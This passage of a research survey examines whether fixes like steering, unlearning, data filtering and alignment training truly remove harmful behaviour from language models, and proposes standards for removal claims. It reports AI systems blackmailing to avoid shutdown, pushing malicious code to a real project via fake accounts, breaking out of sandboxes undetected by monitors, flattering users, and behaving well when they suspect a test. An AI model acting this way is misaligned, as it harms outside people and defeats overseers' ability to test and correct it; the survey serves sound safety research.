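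Neither study compares lookup with readout, and planted facts may not be stored like facts learned from ordinary text. Even when the components behind a behaviour are identified correctly, that information can become outdated. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that further training moves the components behind some behaviours, although factual knowledge in MLP layers is more stable.

### One name for several behaviours

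Harmful behaviours raise a further problem, because one name may cover several mechanisms. Sycophancy, for example, is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated two forms. A model shows sycophantic agreement if it can give the correct answer to 18 − 12 but repeats a user's claim that it is 5. It shows sycophantic praise if it calls the user brilliant. They compared both with genuine agreement, in which the user is right and the model says so.

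They computed a steering vector for each behaviour. In early layers of Qwen3-30B, the vectors for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The vector for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout.

Steering confirmed that the behaviours can change separately. Averaged over layers, the vector for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the other two by at most 1.0 point. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for praise changed praise by 38.8 points, with a side effect of 7.9 points. The separation was weaker but still visible on harder questions about common misconceptions.

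A fix for false agreement may therefore leave flattery unchanged. The evidence is indirect. In the main experiment, the unsteered models almost never agreed with false claims, so the researchers had to increase sycophantic agreement and praise, and suppressed only genuine agreement.

Earlier researchers had nevertheless reduced "sycophancy" with a single vector. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a vector made from examples of several behaviours contains part of each behaviour's direction, so it can change several of them at once. It may also make the model less willing to agree with users who are right.

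### Narrow training with wide effects

In other cases, a narrow change affects unrelated behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. They called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, so the flawed code alone cannot explain the effect. The model may have learned something more general about harming users.

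Internal fixes for emergent misalignment can also carry over. Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a direction from one misaligned model's activations and used it to suppress misalignment in models trained on different data. That year, OpenAI researchers also found a "toxic persona" direction. Adding it made a normal model misbehave, and subtracting it improved a misaligned model.

A small exploratory experiment compared a single direction with a larger repair. It used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to give bad medical advice through LoRA. The researcher ran the original model alongside it and copied over the activations of 17 of its 784 attention heads. Another language model, which did not know which answer came from which version, judged the answers to 36 new medical questions:

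| | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Model trained on bad advice | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| With 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| With safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| With one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The 17 heads nearly restored the original behaviour, but removing one direction did not. In a similar Llama model, copying 14 components raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. The researcher got this result only after loosening a setting in the search.

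The experiment provides little evidence about whether the repair carries over between subjects, because the researcher chose the heads and judged the repair on medical questions. It covers one training run per model. The copied heads also made the model more confident in correct answers to unrelated science questions, so their effect was not specific to medical advice. The method also requires running the original model at the same time, and a developer who can do that could often just use the original.

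### Why some repairs spread

A general tendency to harm users pushes many answers in a similar direction, so one vector can counteract it on questions about medicine, money or code. A fact, by contrast, is relevant to only a few questions, and each answer may use it in a different form, such as a year, a letter or a step in an inference.

The computations that a repair leaves unchanged may also help developers undo harmful fine-tuning but hinder them in removing a fact that the model learned in its original training. LoRA fine-tuning keeps the original weights and adds a small change on top, so the computation that used to produce safe advice is probably still there, and weakening the effect of the added change lets the model give safe advice again. When developers try to remove such a fact, the remaining computations still lead to it.

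This explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not test it directly. If it is right, repairs should spread less when a model acquired a harmful tendency throughout its original training, because the model would have no intact alternative to return to. Success with emergent misalignment would then be a poor guide to removing such a tendency.

### Leaving the material out of training

If developers filter harmful material out of the training data, the model has less opportunity to learn it. Filtering also lasts better than removing knowledge after training, which light further training often reverses. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data without texts about dangerous biology. These models resisted later training on the subject more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added afterwards, and the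 researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Xiang and colleagues' experiment allows a closer comparison between unlearning facts and never learning them, because their base model had never seen the invented authors. After unlearning, the model's activations on questions about the two forgotten authors did not return to those of the base model, although they should have if unlearning had the same effect as leaving the facts out. On English questions, they mostly stayed in the same broad group as the activations of the model that knew the facts.

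Filtering the training data also has drawbacks. Boglioni and colleagues call it the most straightforward solution for personal data but consider retraining a large model too expensive. Developers have to recognise the harmful material in advance, and a filter that deletes every statement that Ron and Ginny are siblings may keep pages about their parents, from which a model could infer the relationship. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

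The way Boglioni and colleagues planted their facts suggests that developers could remove sensitive material without searching for it if they confined it to known weights during training. Developers would still have to label the material beforehand, and Boglioni and colleagues tested this only with details of invented people, which are easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge than a subject like biology.

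## Audits of deployed models, and what a claim of removal must show

The unlearning experiments used models that researchers had altered for the purpose. Developers and outside evaluators have also published several tests of whether an unwanted behaviour is gone from a model already in public use. Most of these tests concern changes to training, which can alter any weight in the model, rather than edits to chosen components. They therefore can't show which component a researcher should edit, but when a training change fails to carry over, the reason can't simply be that somebody picked the wrong layer. The tests also involve long tasks with tools, which experiments on circuits rarely include.

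### Training on the test and training on reasons

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found that Claude sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one of them, an AI system is about to lose its job to a shutdown and has information it could use for blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas:

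| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude helps the user think it through. Claude has no tools and does not face that choice itself, so these conversations resemble the test much less than the other training data, which nearly copies it. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the other data.

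The difference was larger on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on similar dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

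Using training data unlike the test did not help by itself. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to the starting rate. The reasons in the responses seem to matter in both kinds of data, much as an explanation of refraction helped Judd's boys at a new depth.

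Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Although these texts did not target blackmail, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This experiment started from a different model and measured only blackmail, so the 65% is not comparable with the 22% in the table. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later training by reward.

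What a model learns from a fix can also depend on the documents it was trained on earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. The models could still end up with different values if they had first been trained on documents about different specifications of how they should behave.

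Some training fixes carry over well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Because these were the strongest methods from a search, the result shows that wide carry-over is possible but not how common it is.

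Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic about the usual results of alignment training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) writes that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is based on experience with many models.

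### Knowing that an action is wrong and doing it anyway

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. The model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

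Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. During a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

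With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Anyone who had tested Mythos 5 only by asking questions would have concluded that it knew it should not attack. Sun and Kazakov's steering vectors produced the opposite mismatch, in which the model chose the right option but misjudged whether it was eligible. A removal test therefore needs both questions about the behaviour and tasks where the model could carry it out.

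Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to check this.

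### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

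This looks like a successful repair, but Mythos 5.2 also seems to detect when it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use, where it has less reason for suspicion. Let *s* be the share of test runs in which the model considers that it might be in an evaluation, *a* its failure rate in those runs, and *b* its failure rate in the others. The test measures

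$$\text{failure rate in the test} = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

The rate in ordinary use may be closer to *b*. The 3.1% and the 96% come from different tests, but if they came from the same one, they would fit a wide range of values for *b*. If suspicion made no difference, *a* and *b* would both be 3.1%. If the model never failed when it was suspicious, all the failures would come from the 4% of runs in which it wasn't, and *b* would be 0.031/0.04, or about 78%. The second case is extreme, because a model can consider that it is in a test without believing it, and can misbehave even if it does believe it.

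In AISI's replay of the incident, Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. After reading its reasoning, Järviniemi and colleagues thought the improvement might be partly due to its greater awareness of being evaluated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

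Comparing failure rates between runs where the model shows signs of suspecting a test and runs where it doesn't is a partial check. But the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways, and a model can suspect a test without writing that it does. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra didn't write down any steps in AISI's tests when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

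When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is harder to interpret than its bad behaviour. Mythos 5 justified its attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, but the maintainer was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

### An outside review of a safety case

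Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. The report distinguishes misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across all contexts from misalignment that appears only in some. Anthropic argues that an undetected severe case of the first kind is very unlikely, but for the second kind it argues only that the expected harm is low. It lists as limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

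The second kind raises the same difficulty as a fix that works only on some variants.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

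An argument that rests on limited capabilities has to be made again for each more capable model, even if the models' alignment hasn't changed. METR's review was also fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, though it made no redactions.

### Hacking skill without the hacking material

Leaving harmful material out of training avoids some problems of removing it later, but the model may still learn the skill. The Chinese lab Moonshot left cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test only from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%.

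O'Brien and colleagues had more success filtering out texts about dangerous biology. A likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that can read unfamiliar code and find ordinary bugs can probably find many security flaws too, and Moonshot could not remove that ability without making the model worse at programming. Moonshot's filter had an effect, but it would be false to claim that it removed the model's hacking ability.

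### What to state when claiming a removal

A developer who claims to have removed a behaviour should say which variants the evidence covers. The table gives an invented example in which a developer uses a steering vector to stop a model from taking credentials from outside its sandbox.

| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The behaviour | The model uses credentials from outside the sandbox without permission. The claim is about what it tends to do, not what it is able to do. |
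| The comparison | The original model, and the same model with a random vector of equal length |
| The variants tested | 20 kinds of task, drawn at random from 400 combinations of subject, language, tools and task length, with 50 prompts each |
| What was held out | All 20 kinds, drawn after the vector was final. The 12 kinds used to design it have separate results. |
| Side effects | Coding scores before and after, and how often the model now refuses to use credentials it has permission to use |
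| Further training | The same tests after ordinary training on unrelated tasks |
| Signs of suspicion | The share of runs in which the model mentioned a test, with failure rates for both groups |

How the behaviour is described matters because a model may become less inclined to do something while getting better at it. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to escape from the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If the refusal rate was the same for that sandbox, the model escaped undetected in about 16% of runs in it (0.36 × 0.45). A developer could truthfully say that the model is usually unwilling to escape, but not that it is unable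 to.

Held-out variants lose their value once researchers use them to improve the fix. If a vector fails on three of the 20 kinds and the developer adjusts it until it passes, all 20 have become part of the design, and the developer needs new ones. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on cases like the test, because doing so makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

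A claim of removal should include side effects, because a model that refuses every request involving credentials would pass the removal test but be useless for many jobs.

Tests after further training are necessary because developers keep updating their models, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. In the unlearning experiments, a little further training often brought back the removed knowledge. A useful report would include how much training the developer tried, what data they used, and whether that data was related to the behaviour they meant to remove.

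### The arithmetic of untested variants

A large number of prompts can make the evidence for a removal look stronger than it is. Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of all prompts of one kind. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

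For 1,000 prompts, the bound is 0.3%. But if all of the prompts were English questions in a chat, the bound applies only to such questions, not to requests in Turkish or long tasks with tools.

To say something about kinds of task that nobody has tested, the developer has to treat the kinds themselves as the sample. The same formula then gives an upper bound on the share of kinds that fail:

| Kinds tested, with no failures | Share of all kinds that could still fail |
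|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The developer in the invented example also used 1,000 prompts, but spread them over 20 kinds. If none failed, up to about 56 of the 400 kinds (14%) could still fail.

Even this bound assumes that the test will detect any kind of prompt on which the model fails. If the model fails on 10% of the prompts of some kind, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 50 prompts is 99.5% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If it fails on only 1%, the chance is 39%, and as many as 35% of all kinds could have failures at that rate without the developer seeing one. Spreading a fixed number of prompts over more kinds therefore covers more variants, but makes rare failures within each kind easier to miss.

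The bound also holds only if the developer drew the kinds at random from a list, and it covers only the kinds on that list. Järviniemi and colleagues built an evaluation with 100 varied scenarios, and if these were random draws, a model that passed all of them would have a bound of 3%. But every scenario is a cybersecurity challenge in which the model could attack outsiders through their software, so the result would not cover blackmail or sabotage. Kinds that differ only slightly, such as ten similar wordings of one task, also count for less than the same number of independent draws.

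Finally, a fix that fails on only a few kinds of request protects ordinary users better than it stops people who want the behaviour. If it fails on 5% of kinds, a user who asks for one thing in one way will probably never notice. Someone who tries 20 kinds at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one that produces the behaviour, and can then use it again.
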